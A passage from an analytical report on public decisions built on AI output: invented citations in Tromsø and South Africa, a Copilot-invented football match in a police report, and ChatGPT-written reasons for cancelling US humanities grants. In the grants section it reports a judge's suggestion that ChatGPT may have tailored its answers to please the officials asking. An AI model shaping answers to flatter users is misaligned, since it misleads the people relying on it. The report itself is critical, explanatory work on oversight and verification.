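This makes it harder to accept PwC's most reassuring conclusion, that AI had no effect on the proposal. PwC reasoned that the council had already chosen fewer and larger schools in 2021, so the invented research on school size could not have changed the outcome. That is a fair argument about the general direction, but the council had not chosen which schools to close, which was what parents cared about. PwC itself found it unclear what had decided the proposed structure. If nobody can reconstruct why these eight schools were on the list, nobody can rule out that ChatGPT's answers played a part. The logs don't prove that they did, since someone can ask a question without following the answer.

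iTromsø had used a language model on the same subject. Its journalists loaded thousands of pages of municipal documents into a search tool that answered questions with references to the passages it had used, and checked the answers against them. The newspaper and the municipality were using similar technology, but the newspaper's tool started from documents that existed.

The municipality withdrew the report. The director of education and the municipal director both left their posts. The municipal director left in September 2025, after a separate scandal over unlawful contracts and new complaints. In April 2026 the municipality invited bids for a new evidence base, due on 1 June. In its notice, *Knowledge basis nursery and school structure Tromsø municipality* (2026), it asks for one that is "comprehensive, knowledge-based and verifiable". The notice doesn't define "verifiable", although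 the full tender documents may.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's draft AI policy reached a higher level of government, the cabinet, which approved it for public comment on 25 March 2026 and at a special sitting on 1 April. The communications department published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The draft would have required organisations to keep meaningful human oversight of critical decisions made with AI.

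Article One, an outside organisation, wrote a letter identifying six fictitious sources in South Africa's draft AI policy. iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* reports that the letter prompted an investigation by the news site News24. The citations named real journals, and authors who had never written on the topics. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

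Counts of the invented references differ. Malatsi told Parliament in May that there were at most six, according to iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*. In *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper puts them at at least 10% of the academic references. Both can be right if the list had 60 academic references or fewer.

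The draft passed through several hands before it was published, and only one group appears to have had any duty to check the references.

| Who | What they did with the draft | Duty to check references |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in the department | Wrote it and checked its quality | Yes, to judge by the minister's promise of discipline for "those responsible for drafting and quality assurance" |
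| Acting director-general | Wrote the foreword | None made public |
| Minister's office | Commented on it from the first draft onwards | None made public; the office assumed the references were sound |
| Cabinet, including the president | Approved it for public comment | None made public |
| Minister | Signed the gazette notice | None made public |

It is unclear from the minister's phrase whether drafting and quality assurance were separate jobs. If the same officials did both, the draft was checked once and then approved several times.

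Malatsi told Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that his office had given the department robust feedback from the first draft. But "we didn't interrogate the bibliography", he said in the same interview, as quoted in iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. He explained that he had assumed officials working honestly would not rely on AI without declaring it.

A minister's office can reasonably concentrate on the substance, but Malatsi's should have asked who had verified the sources instead of assuming that somebody more junior had. Malatsi has since concluded that one should go through every detail, down to the commas, which no minister has time to do. It would have helped him more if the cover sheet had named the person who opened the references.

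He also argues that using AI to research or draft a document is unethical only when the author doesn't declare it. But a declaration alone would not have been enough, since in Tromsø a colleague suspected AI use and the references still went out.

### Suspensions and an unfinished investigation

On 30 April the department's director-general announced the suspension of two officials pending an investigation. Neither she nor the minister named them. TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) notes that the home affairs department had suspended two officials days earlier over fabricated references in a white paper on citizenship and immigration. The cabinet had approved that paper too.

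In May, members of Parliament's communications committee were dissatisfied with the department's explanation, ITWeb reported. The internal investigation was still running in July. On 17 November the department was due to update the committee on the redraft, but the official who attended said she had no mandate to lead the delegation. iAfrica's article on that meeting, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, mentions no result of the investigation. The public therefore still doesn't know who added the references, which tool produced them or whether anyone inside the department had objected.

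The department has appointed a panel of outside experts to review the document and verify its references. The department aims to take a new draft to the cabinet by March 2027, eleven months after the withdrawal. The World Bank left South Africa off its map of countries with a national AI strategy and cited the withdrawal as the reason.

### When the text comes from outside

Governments also receive invented references from people they have paid or appointed. Deloitte charged Australia's employment department about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the review in 2025, and Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed the use of a language model in the corrected version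 and repaid part of its fee.

In August 2025, a panel led by two professors produced a long-term education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. CBC, the public broadcaster, found at least 15 citations in the plan to works that appeared not to exist. One matched a made-up example from a university's guide to citing sources, which suggested but did not prove that a language model had supplied it.

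A department that commissions a report has no access to the working document, where a colleague might have left a comment, or to the chat logs, both of which the managers in Tromsø could have seen. The authors' reputation also discourages checking, because officials hire consultants and appoint professors for their expertise. But before the work begins, a department could require the authors to disclose any use of AI, provide a copy of each source and accept a lower fee if a reference proves false. Tromsø can set such conditions in its new tender, and will need to, because evidence bought from outside is no more likely to be true.

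### What an invented reference proves

An invented reference shows that nobody read the source, and it leaves the claim citing it unsupported, although the claim may still be true. It doesn't prove that AI wrote the rest of the document. DLA Piper thought the six fictitious sources in South Africa's draft suggested that AI tools had generated it, but a single official could have produced them by asking a chatbot to fill out a thin bibliography.

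Defenders of these documents have said that the invented references made no difference. PwC said this about the Tromsø proposal, and Deloitte about its findings and recommendations. News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in a white paper from South Africa's home affairs department. The department said they made no difference because they appeared only in a separate list at the end and the text never cited them.

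The home affairs argument is the strongest of these on its own terms, since a reference that supports no sentence can't have made any sentence false. But it leaves open what the white paper did rely on. A list of more than 100 works implies that the authors consulted research. If they reached their position without it, the list misled everyone who took it as a sign of careful work, presumably including some members of the cabinet.

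Rudge noted that in the Australian correction, Deloitte had in places replaced one invented reference with several real ones. He took this to mean that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. An author who had misremembered a title would have substituted the right one. Looking for real sources to fit an unchanged sentence repeats what happened in Tromsø, although there the sources were invented.

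Invented references are a reason to distrust the rest of a document, mainly because the check that would have exposed them would also have caught other errors. Anyone who had opened the references in Tromsø to see whether they supported the text would have found that some did not exist. The invented references therefore suggest that nobody had compared the real ones with the text either. Journalists later traced many pages to other reports, copied without acknowledgement, and iTromsø reported about 100 arithmetical errors in the school documents.

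Still, a government need not always discard the document. Lucien Pierce, a South African technology lawyer quoted by Africa Legal, considered the draft AI policy well thought through and suited to local circumstances, and warned against discarding it. Malatsi could have published a corrected reference list, marked the passages that had lost their support and extended the deadline for comments. That would have been faster, but the public would have had to trust the same department to decide which passages were affected. Withdrawal was defensible because the investigation had barely begun. A provenance record would have shown officials which parts came from the model, making withdrawal easier to avoid.

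### Why outsiders found what insiders had passed

Outsiders in South Africa caught the invented sources quickly, and the draft policy was withdrawn sixteen days after publication. In Tromsø the discovery took more than five weeks, during which the municipality held a round of public meetings. Parents and school staff complained at those meetings of a thin factual basis, but the invented studies came to light only on 27 March, after teacher education staff at the University of Tromsø began writing a formal response.

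These academics had to read the research to comment on it, which no manager in the municipality had needed to do, and they could not find it. They knew the field, so when a study by a familiar author was missing, they had reason to suspect the reference rather than their own knowledge. They also did not risk offending a colleague and were not working to a Monday deadline.

iTromsø then repeated the check. Its journalists searched the web, university archives, library catalogues and Norway's national register of research, and telephoned researchers whom the report had cited. None of this required access to anything secret. A municipal employee with a telephone could have done it in January.

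The public can also find more errors than officials without being more careful, because more people read the paper. Suppose each of 200 readers of a consultation paper has only a 2% chance of looking up one of the invented references. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. For five officials with the same habits, the chance is about 10%.

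The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the officials. Newspapers don't report it when a team leader finds an invented reference and sends the draft back, so the known cases are all ones that internal reviewers missed, and nobody knows how many they catch.

The Tromsø report and the South African draft were consultation papers, published so that outsiders could criticise them. Most advice to ministers never reaches outside readers. A submission about rural buses, for example, goes to a handful of people and then into the minister's red box. If it cites an invented evaluation and nobody checks the source, the error may never be discovered.

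### Checking references before sign-off

Checking that a source exists is one of the easiest controls. It requires no subject knowledge or authority, so a junior official or a librarian can do it. If each reference takes five minutes, a list of 60 takes five hours, compared with the eleven months South Africa lost over the invented sources in its draft AI policy.

Checking a sample is even quicker, but it works better when invented references are more common. An AI-detection tool that iTromsø tried counted 18 references in the Tromsø report, of which seven were invented. The table shows the chance that a reviewer who picks references at random finds at least one that doesn't exist. For South Africa, it is based on an assumed six invented references among 60 academic ones.

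| References looked up | Tromsø (7 of 18 invented) | South Africa (6 of 60 invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 28% |
| 5 | 95% | 42% |
| 10 | More than 99% | 68% |
| 20 | Whole list checked | 92% |

If a section head in Tromsø had spent 15 minutes that weekend checking three references, they would very probably have stopped the report. In South Africa, checking three references would have had an almost three-in-four chance of missing the problem, so somebody needed to check the whole list. A single reference with no source is enough to send a paper back, because it is a reason to check all the others.

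Some real works will also fail the test, since old municipal reports and unpublished theses often don't appear in any catalogue. The reviewer should then ask the drafter for a copy. Departments could also have drafters file the relevant page of every source with the paper. The work would then fall to the person who is supposed to have read the source, and anyone higher up could open the page in seconds.

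A catalogue search shows only that a source exists. If a model had cited a real study of small rural schools but reversed its findings, the reference would still have passed this check. To catch such an error, someone who understands the subject has to read the cited page and compare it with the sentence that relies on it. South Africa's expert panel is well qualified to do this, and it would be a better use of its members' time than looking up titles.

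## West Midlands Police: an invented football match in a report to a safety committee

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a safety committee in Birmingham a report that mentioned a match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv that never took place. The claim came from Microsoft Copilot. Unlike the consultation papers in Tromsø and South Africa, this report was confidential, and journalists could check it only because somebody leaked it.

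The committee advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans no tickets for a Europa League match on 6 November. It gave this advice on 16 October, eight days before it met to discuss the report with the invented match, although the ban is often blamed on that AI error. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter of 14 January to the home secretary, gives the most careful account of the dates. Sir Andy Cooke was the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, who inspects the police forces of England and Wales. His team had interviewed 20 people and received about 200 documents, and he stressed that his views were preliminary.

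### The commanders and the advisory group

British police run large operations with three levels of command. The gold commander sets the strategy, the silver commander turns it into a plan, and each bronze commander runs one part of it, such as intelligence or contact with local communities. Here the gold commander was an assistant chief constable, one of the most senior officers in the force.

The force appointed an intelligence bronze commander for this match, which it would not normally do for football. Mike O'Hara, who took over as gold commander on 17 October, described the role to MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The intelligence bronze commander gathers material from every source, and specialist staff assess it and try to corroborate it before it goes to the gold and silver commanders. Another officer explained that the police call material intelligence only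 after such an assessment. Unassessed material, including an answer from Copilot, is classed as information.

The police gave their advice to a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council. These groups advise councils on the conditions to attach to a sports ground's safety certificate, so the council was ultimately responsible for the decision. In practice, the police's input influenced the decision most, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office.

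### What came before the ban and what came after

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Errors found later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | An officer discussed Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam with Dutch police by video | Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer threw away his handwritten notes |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefed the group orally | One, about the burning of flags, which another officer introduced |
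| 10 October | The gold commander wrote to the group's chair | Several inaccurate statements about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | Officers briefed the group orally, and it advised a ban | None of those in the letter |
| 24 October | The group considered the silver commander's written report | The letter's errors and more, including the invented match |

The group can't have based its advice of 16 October on a match that first appeared in the written report. But Cooke says the inaccuracies "would of course have been in the gold and silver commanders’ minds" when they recommended the ban. This is a reasonable inference, since the gold commander had put several of the inaccuracies in a letter six days earlier.

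O'Hara's evidence suggests that the commanders had heard about the invented match too. He told MPs that staff had presented the search result at the first gold meeting, when the force still planned to admit the away fans. The earliest gold meeting that Cooke's team reviewed was on 17 September. If that was the first, the match went unchallenged for five weeks.

In February 2026, the Home Affairs Committee went further than Cooke. It had seen confidential evidence that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, and it reported that the gold commander's letter of 10 October contained information from an AI search, though it didn't specify which statements. Some AI-generated material evidently reached the group's chair before the ban, so the AI errors may have affected the decision.

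It is hard to judge how much they mattered because the force had other reasons for its advice. In early September it had received intelligence, which it rated high-confidence, of calls for local people to arm themselves before the match. Dutch officers had also said that they would never want Maccabi Tel Aviv to play in Amsterdam again. They later confirmed the remark to the committee, but explained that they meant the disorder on both sides. The group might well have advised a ban without anything from Copilot.

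The report had a better chance of affecting the group's next decision. After public criticism of the ban, the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". He said the group would rely on the report, and the ban was kept in place. The West Ham match may still have had little influence, because the sentence Cooke quotes doesn't mention any trouble at it.

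### One error from Copilot and seven others

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributes only the first to Copilot. The other seven concern Amsterdam.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | No such match; an interviewee said it came from a Copilot search |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders said 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 |
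| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
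| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | Pro-Palestinian demonstrators apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

People can make errors like these without AI. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, defended the figure of 5,000 as a "professional assumption" about how many officers the whole operation would have needed. The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. By either account, the number did not come from a language model. The force had also assessed the official Dutch reports, which correctly described who ended up in the canal.

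Given the committee's later evidence, Copilot may be the source of more than one row of the table. Nobody outside the investigations can tell which rows, because the report didn't mark where each claim came from. A record of each claim's source would have let the commanders, and later the inspectors, tell a misremembered conversation from a chatbot's answer.

All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or put more of the blame on the Maccabi fans. The list is only a selection, but careless mistakes would usually err in both directions. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits an existing view, had influenced both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it presented them. He found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation. The Home Affairs Committee agreed about the bias but was harsher,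 concluding that the force had selected evidence partly to justify the ban.

Confirmation bias makes machine-generated advice more dangerous, because readers are less likely to check a false statement that supports what they already think. Experiments on selective adherence have tested whether officials treat a machine's advice this way. Confirmation bias explains the claims about Amsterdam better than it explains the West Ham match. If O'Hara is right, the force still meant to admit the fans when the search took place, so nobody was looking for a reason to ban them.

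The invented match probably stayed in the report because nobody followed up on it. An officer who believed that police in London had dealt with the same fans two years earlier had an obvious reason to call them and ask how the match had gone, which would have exposed the error within minutes. Cooke notes that the force spoke only to the Dutch police, even though Maccabi had played European matches in other countries more recently.

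Guildford told MPs that the member of staff had first looked in the system that football officers use for reports on earlier games, and had found nothing relevant. The member of staff kept looking, and Copilot supplied the invented match. The national head of football policing also checked the system and confirmed that it held no record of trouble at Maccabi's matches in Britain. Paul Kohler, one of the MPs, suggested that the lack of records had answered the question, since it meant there had been no incidents.

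### The checks that the report bypassed

The group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The force had people whose job was to provide that, but some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence structure, and the intelligence bronze commander had no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force had therefore failed to validate all the material it relied on.

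The intelligence bronze commander might also have missed the West Ham match, especially if it had been in the briefings since September. But a specialist would have had reason to ask for the source of each claim, and would probably have noticed another serious mistake, which was that the force had not removed sensitive intelligence from the report before sharing it.

The silver commander had approval, in Cooke's words, "from the most senior level of the force". That approval gave the report authority but did not make it more accurate, and the same was true of the cabinet's approval of South Africa's draft AI policy. O'Hara, the new gold commander, had inherited the operation a week before. He told MPs that he did not see the chair's email asking for a clearer rationale until November or December.

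The advisory group was the next reviewer, and it objected. On 9 October its chair wrote that there had been "challenge" to the proposal and asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale". The police replied the next day with the inaccurate letter. After 16 October the chair asked for the supporting information in writing and received a report with substantially more material than the oral briefings. Each time the chair asked for a stronger case, the police made more claims, some of them false. Asking for the sources of two or three existing claims would have been a better test.

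The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for not probing further, because the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The criticism is partly fair, but Cooke thought the force had argued its case so emphatically that members had little or no option but to accept it. The police had also sent an unusually large and senior delegation, and few people on a council committee will tell a group of senior officers that they have the facts wrong.

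Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, was supposed to hold Guildford, the chief constable, to account. In December he told MPs that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from an official Dutch report that contradicted the intelligence. Unlike the advisory group's members, Foster already had the evidence he needed, but he still relied on Guildford.

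### "We do not use AI"

On 1 December 2025 Guildford told MPs that the West Ham claim was wrong and had come from "social media scraping". The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* reports that Kohler, one of the MPs, asked whether somebody had done an AI search and "just whacked it into" the report. Guildford denied it.

On 6 January Guildford came back with a note on the subject. "We do not use AI," he said, adding that one person had done a Google search. The committee's chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function, and he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. O'Hara, sitting beside him, also said that nobody had used AI. Guildford had given Cooke's inspectors the same answer, but another interviewee told them that the match came from Copilot and was "an AI hallucination".

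Guildford corrected himself in a letter dated 12 January, six weeks after the first denial. He offered a "profound apology" and wrote that his belief had been "honestly held", according to Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*.

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose. Its evidence suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him about it at first. But people inside the force knew by 6 January, and MPs had asked him directly five weeks earlier. The committee called his failure to find out "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

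A chief constable can't be expected to know how every member of staff looks things up, but Parliament questions him on the assumption that he can find out when it matters. Here MPs received a false answer twice, apparently without any witness lying. This happened because both the original error and Guildford's account of it came from his staff, and he passed them on without seeing what they were based on.

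Unauthorised use made this more likely, since the person who knew the truth had a reason to keep quiet. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because Copilot can work as a search tool and someone who typed a question into it might honestly call that a search. Guildford would have done better to ask for the web page that reported the match, which nobody could have produced because the match was invented.

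### Retirement, suspension and a misconduct investigation

Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, said on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford. He retired two days later. The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement* reports that Foster had the power to dismiss him but didn't use it. The force also suspended Copilot, which removes one source of invented matches. But if its use was already unauthorised, another ban may not achieve much. The suspension also doesn't give the intelligence bronze commander a role in the next report.

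Cooke planned to examine six other forces and to address the wider questions in a final report. In April the government promised to explore stronger guidance for safety advisory groups after further inspections, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The MPs had also asked the government to consider a way to escalate cases whose consequences go beyond safety.

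The police watchdog, the IOPC (Independent Office for Police Conduct), announced on 26 August 2026 that it was investigating five people. It saw indications of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, by a senior officer who led the compiling of the report, and by a member of staff. The other two, both senior officers, are being investigated for possible misconduct. The IOPC has not decided whether any of the five has a case to answer. It also says the report of 24 October underpinned the ban. That fits the group's second look at the decision but not the original advice.

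The member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The senior officer allegedly failed to make sure that the report was accurate. Guildford may have overseen the report without ensuring that anyone scrutinised it properly. The investigators will have to decide how thoroughly a chief constable should check a document that he approves but didn't write.

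## The US humanities endowment: ChatGPT's reasons for ending grants

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums and other recipients lost grants worth over $100 million in total from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. The notices carried the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, but he had not written them or drawn up the list of grants to cancel. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT had supplied reasons for ending many of the grants. He objected to some of the cancellations before they took effect, but they went ahead.

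Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled on 7 May 2026 that the grant cancellations were unlawful. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs how they came about, using sworn testimony and the emails and spreadsheets the government had to hand over.

### How a grant normally reached the chairman

An application to NEH normally goes first to a panel of peer reviewers. The agency's staff then make a recommendation, and the application goes to the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the chair and 26 private citizens whom the president appoints for their knowledge of the humanities. With narrow exceptions, such as grants of $30,000 or less, the law forbids the chair to approve or reject an application before receiving the Council's advice. The chair doesn't have to follow that advice, but Adam Wolfson, a senior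 NEH official who has also served as acting chairman, testified that chairs follow it more than 90% of the time because they trust the peer reviewers (page 7 of the opinion).

That rate could be a sign of rubber-stamping, but a chair who reread every application would probably agree with most of the recommendations too. The deference was reasonable because specialists had examined each proposal, the staff and the Council had considered it again, and the chair knew what those reviews involved. Nobody is qualified to judge both an edition of Roman laws and an exhibition about whaling. The chair could also still reject a recommendation.

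NEH rarely took back a grant. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cases in roughly two decades, and the ones he remembered involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grant.

### A question with no definition

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice, as far as the law allowed. Another order the same day covered "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. McDonald testified that they did this to identify grants the agency might end.

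On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh came to meet the agency's leaders. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up by executive order to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

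Fox then turned to the grants that the staff had rated as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin its answer with yes or no and add an explanation, all in less than 120 characters (opinion, pp. 21–22).

Almost every part of this prompt made a "yes" more likely. The words "at all" meant that any connection to DEI counted, and most projects about people relate to diversity in some way. The limit of 120 characters, about 20 words, left room for a reason but little room to express doubt. The staff's scale had distinguished a passing mention from a central theme, but a yes-or-no answer treats them alike. Fox also gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI, and he didn't know how it interpreted the term.

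A language model writes from beginning to end. Unless it works through the question first, it writes "Yes" before it has produced any reason, and the explanation that follows has to fit that answer.

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not look at the applications, which would have shown what the projects involved. He thought the descriptions in the spreadsheet were thorough.

ChatGPT classified a grant to the Whaling Museum & Education Center as DEI because the project description promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. The museum wanted to improve how it explained whaling history, in a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. ChatGPT answered that an "inclusive and impactful experience" was in line with DEI principles, but a museum may use "inclusive" to mean that an exhibit suits children as well as adults.

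Another grant paid for a history called "How the City Became Plastic", about the plastics industry's campaign to change American building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT's response was "Yes", a one-sentence summary of the description, and "#DEI". The summary doesn't mention diversity, equity or inclusion, or any group of people except municipal officials.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied reasons to please them. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT sometimes answered "No", as it did for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss books about war. It answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions. The mention of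 an ethnic group seems to have made the difference.

The judge gives many examples of absurd answers from ChatGPT but no error rate, which would be hard to calculate because nobody had decided what counted as DEI.

### One list for staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers

Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into his spreadsheets and combined its answers with the staff's ratings. The final lists marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a "DEI Rationale". McDonald received the lists without being told how the rationales were produced.

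This hid the most useful fact about many of the entries, that ChatGPT's "Yes" contradicted a human assessment. Fox had asked ChatGPT about grants for which the staff had found no connection to the banned subjects. If the list had shown both opinions side by side, with their sources, McDonald could have gone straight to the disagreements. The judge mentions one grant that DOGE added to the list, for Holocaust education at Seton Hall, a Catholic university. McDonald testified that he considered it neither DEI nor wasteful.

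Suppose a list contains 1,000 grants marked "Yes". Staff marked 500 of them, with an error rate of about 5%, and a machine marked the other 500, with an error rate of about 45%. A reviewer who checks 20 entries at random will find about five mistakes. He can then estimate that roughly a quarter of the list is wrong, but he doesn't know where the errors are concentrated, so he has to recheck all 1,000 or let the errors through. If he knows where each entry came from, he can check ten of each kind. He will probably find most of the mistakes among the machine's ten, and can then concentrate on the 500 grants it marked.

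Merging the lists also made ChatGPT's answers look more credible than they were. An acting chairman who knew that his staff had been rating grants had good grounds to assume that a person was responsible for each reason. A record of each reason's source, even just an extra column in the spreadsheet, would have prevented this.

### What the acting chairman could do

McDonald was better placed to object than most people who receive a finished list. He was also the agency's general counsel, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the groups that sued. The law gave the chair authority over the grants.

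On 31 March Fox told McDonald that DOGE needed a plan for the final cancellations by the next morning. Fox mentioned "pressure from the top" and said he would prefer McDonald to stay on DOGE's side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to make McDonald hurry.

McDonald wrote to Fox on 1 April, arguing that DOGE should let projects continue where the rationale itself made clear that they had no DEI component, since nothing justified cancelling them. He had noticed this from the rationales alone, without knowing that a machine had written them. A plausible rationale that misdescribed the project would have been much harder to spot. The number of entries also made checking difficult, since reading all 1,477 at one minute each takes almost 25 hours.

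In the same email McDonald conceded, "as you've made clear, it's your decision" (page 28). Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

DOGE staff wrote the notices, typed McDonald's signature at the bottom and sent them from an email address outside the agency. The staff told recipients to email McDonald with urgent questions, although he could not have reversed any of the cancellations.

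McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon didn't believe him, partly because he could not explain DOGE's choices. For instance, he did not know why it had kept a grant for 200 new encyclopaedia entries on Virginia in the revolutionary era while cancelling others. She concluded that his only real decision had been to let DOGE use his name.

The usual problem with sign-off is that officials who could stop a paper have not checked its sources, as with the managers in Tromsø and the ministers in South Africa. McDonald had read enough to object, but he no longer had the power to stop anything. He testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to end, so he might have challenged the whole method if he had known about it, but Fox and Cavanaugh could have rejected that objection too.

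McDonald could still have refused to let his name be used. That probably wouldn't have saved any grants, since Fox's message implied that DOGE would go ahead with or without him. But the recipients would have known who had made the decision. Some found out anyway when NEH officials wrote to them that the cancellations came from DOGE. The signature still misleads people. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) describes McDonald as having cancelled the grants himself, relying on information from subordinates.

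### Twenty-seven documents and no mention of AI

The recipients knew even less than McDonald. In the notice that the judge reproduces, NEH told them that their grant no longer served the agency's needs and failed to comply with the grant terms, and that NEH was redirecting money towards the president's agenda. The notice did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. Nobody had told the whaling museum that the word "inclusive" mattered, so it could hardly explain what it meant by it.

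A lawsuit should have brought out the real reasons quickly. When an American court reviews a federal agency's decision, it normally relies on the administrative record, which contains the documents officials considered, directly or indirectly, in making that decision. The court must judge the decision on the reasons officials had at the time, so that the government's lawyers can't come up with better ones afterwards.

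The government first produced a record of 27 documents, all generated by NEH. According to pages 33 to 35 of the opinion, the record did not identify the criteria for choosing which grants to end or the people who had applied them, or show that anyone had used keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 the judge ruled that the record was incomplete. She ordered the government to add to it and allowed the plaintiffs to demand further evidence. About 3,700 more documents followed, which, together with the testimony, revealed the use of ChatGPT.

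Without that material, the court could not compare the official explanation with what officials had actually done. In 2025, before the plaintiffs had obtained any evidence from the government, the judge found that they had not shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had exceeded its powers. In 2026 she decided that claim in their favour. She had thought from the start that their free-speech claim would probably succeed, so the missing documents mattered most to the question of who had made the decision to end the grants.

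The gap arose partly because Fox, who wrote the prompt, worked for DOGE, while the first record came only from NEH. When an outside team supplies machine-generated advice, the agency may have the output on file but not the prompt that produced it. The judge nevertheless found that the government had not made a good-faith search of all the relevant sources, and that the court had received false assurances that the record was complete.

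Some messages are permanently lost because the officials used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The judge declined to penalise the government for the loss, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to keep evidence from them.

In Tromsø, journalists obtained the ChatGPT logs by appealing to the county governor. The American grant recipients had to file a federal lawsuit and wait many months for comparable records. An individual scholar who had lost a $6,000 stipend would have had little reason to sue alone.

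### What the court decided

The judge ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds.

| Ground | What the judge held |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Congress gave the power over these grants to NEH's chair. DOGE had no such power, but its staff made the decisions |
| Freedom of speech | The government ended grants because it associated them with DEI or with the previous administration |
| Equal protection | The government used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants |

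The government argued that McDonald had made the decision and that DOGE had only advised him. It also said that a new administration may change its spending priorities and doesn't have to subsidise every kind of speech. The judge accepted that an administration can set new priorities for future grants within the law. But NEH had already awarded these grants, and Congress had told it to support work on minority, rural and tribal communities, subjects that DOGE treated as grounds for cancellation.

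The government separately argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step". The judge replied on pages 93 and 94 that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had let continue after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason. The judge compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the AI.

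Her answer is convincing, because the opposite rule would let officials escape responsibility for any decision by passing it through a machine. Her answer also doesn't depend on how carefully Fox checked ChatGPT's reasons. If he had rejected half of them, the government would still have been responsible for the half he used. European law puts more weight on whether the person reviewing a machine's recommendation had real authority to depart from it.

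The ruling doesn't forbid agencies to use AI to review grants. DOGE would have lacked legal authority even if Fox had read every application. A more accurate model wouldn't have cured the violation of free speech either. Officials ended grants because they thought the grants concerned DEI, and the judge held that it made no difference whether they were right (page 135).

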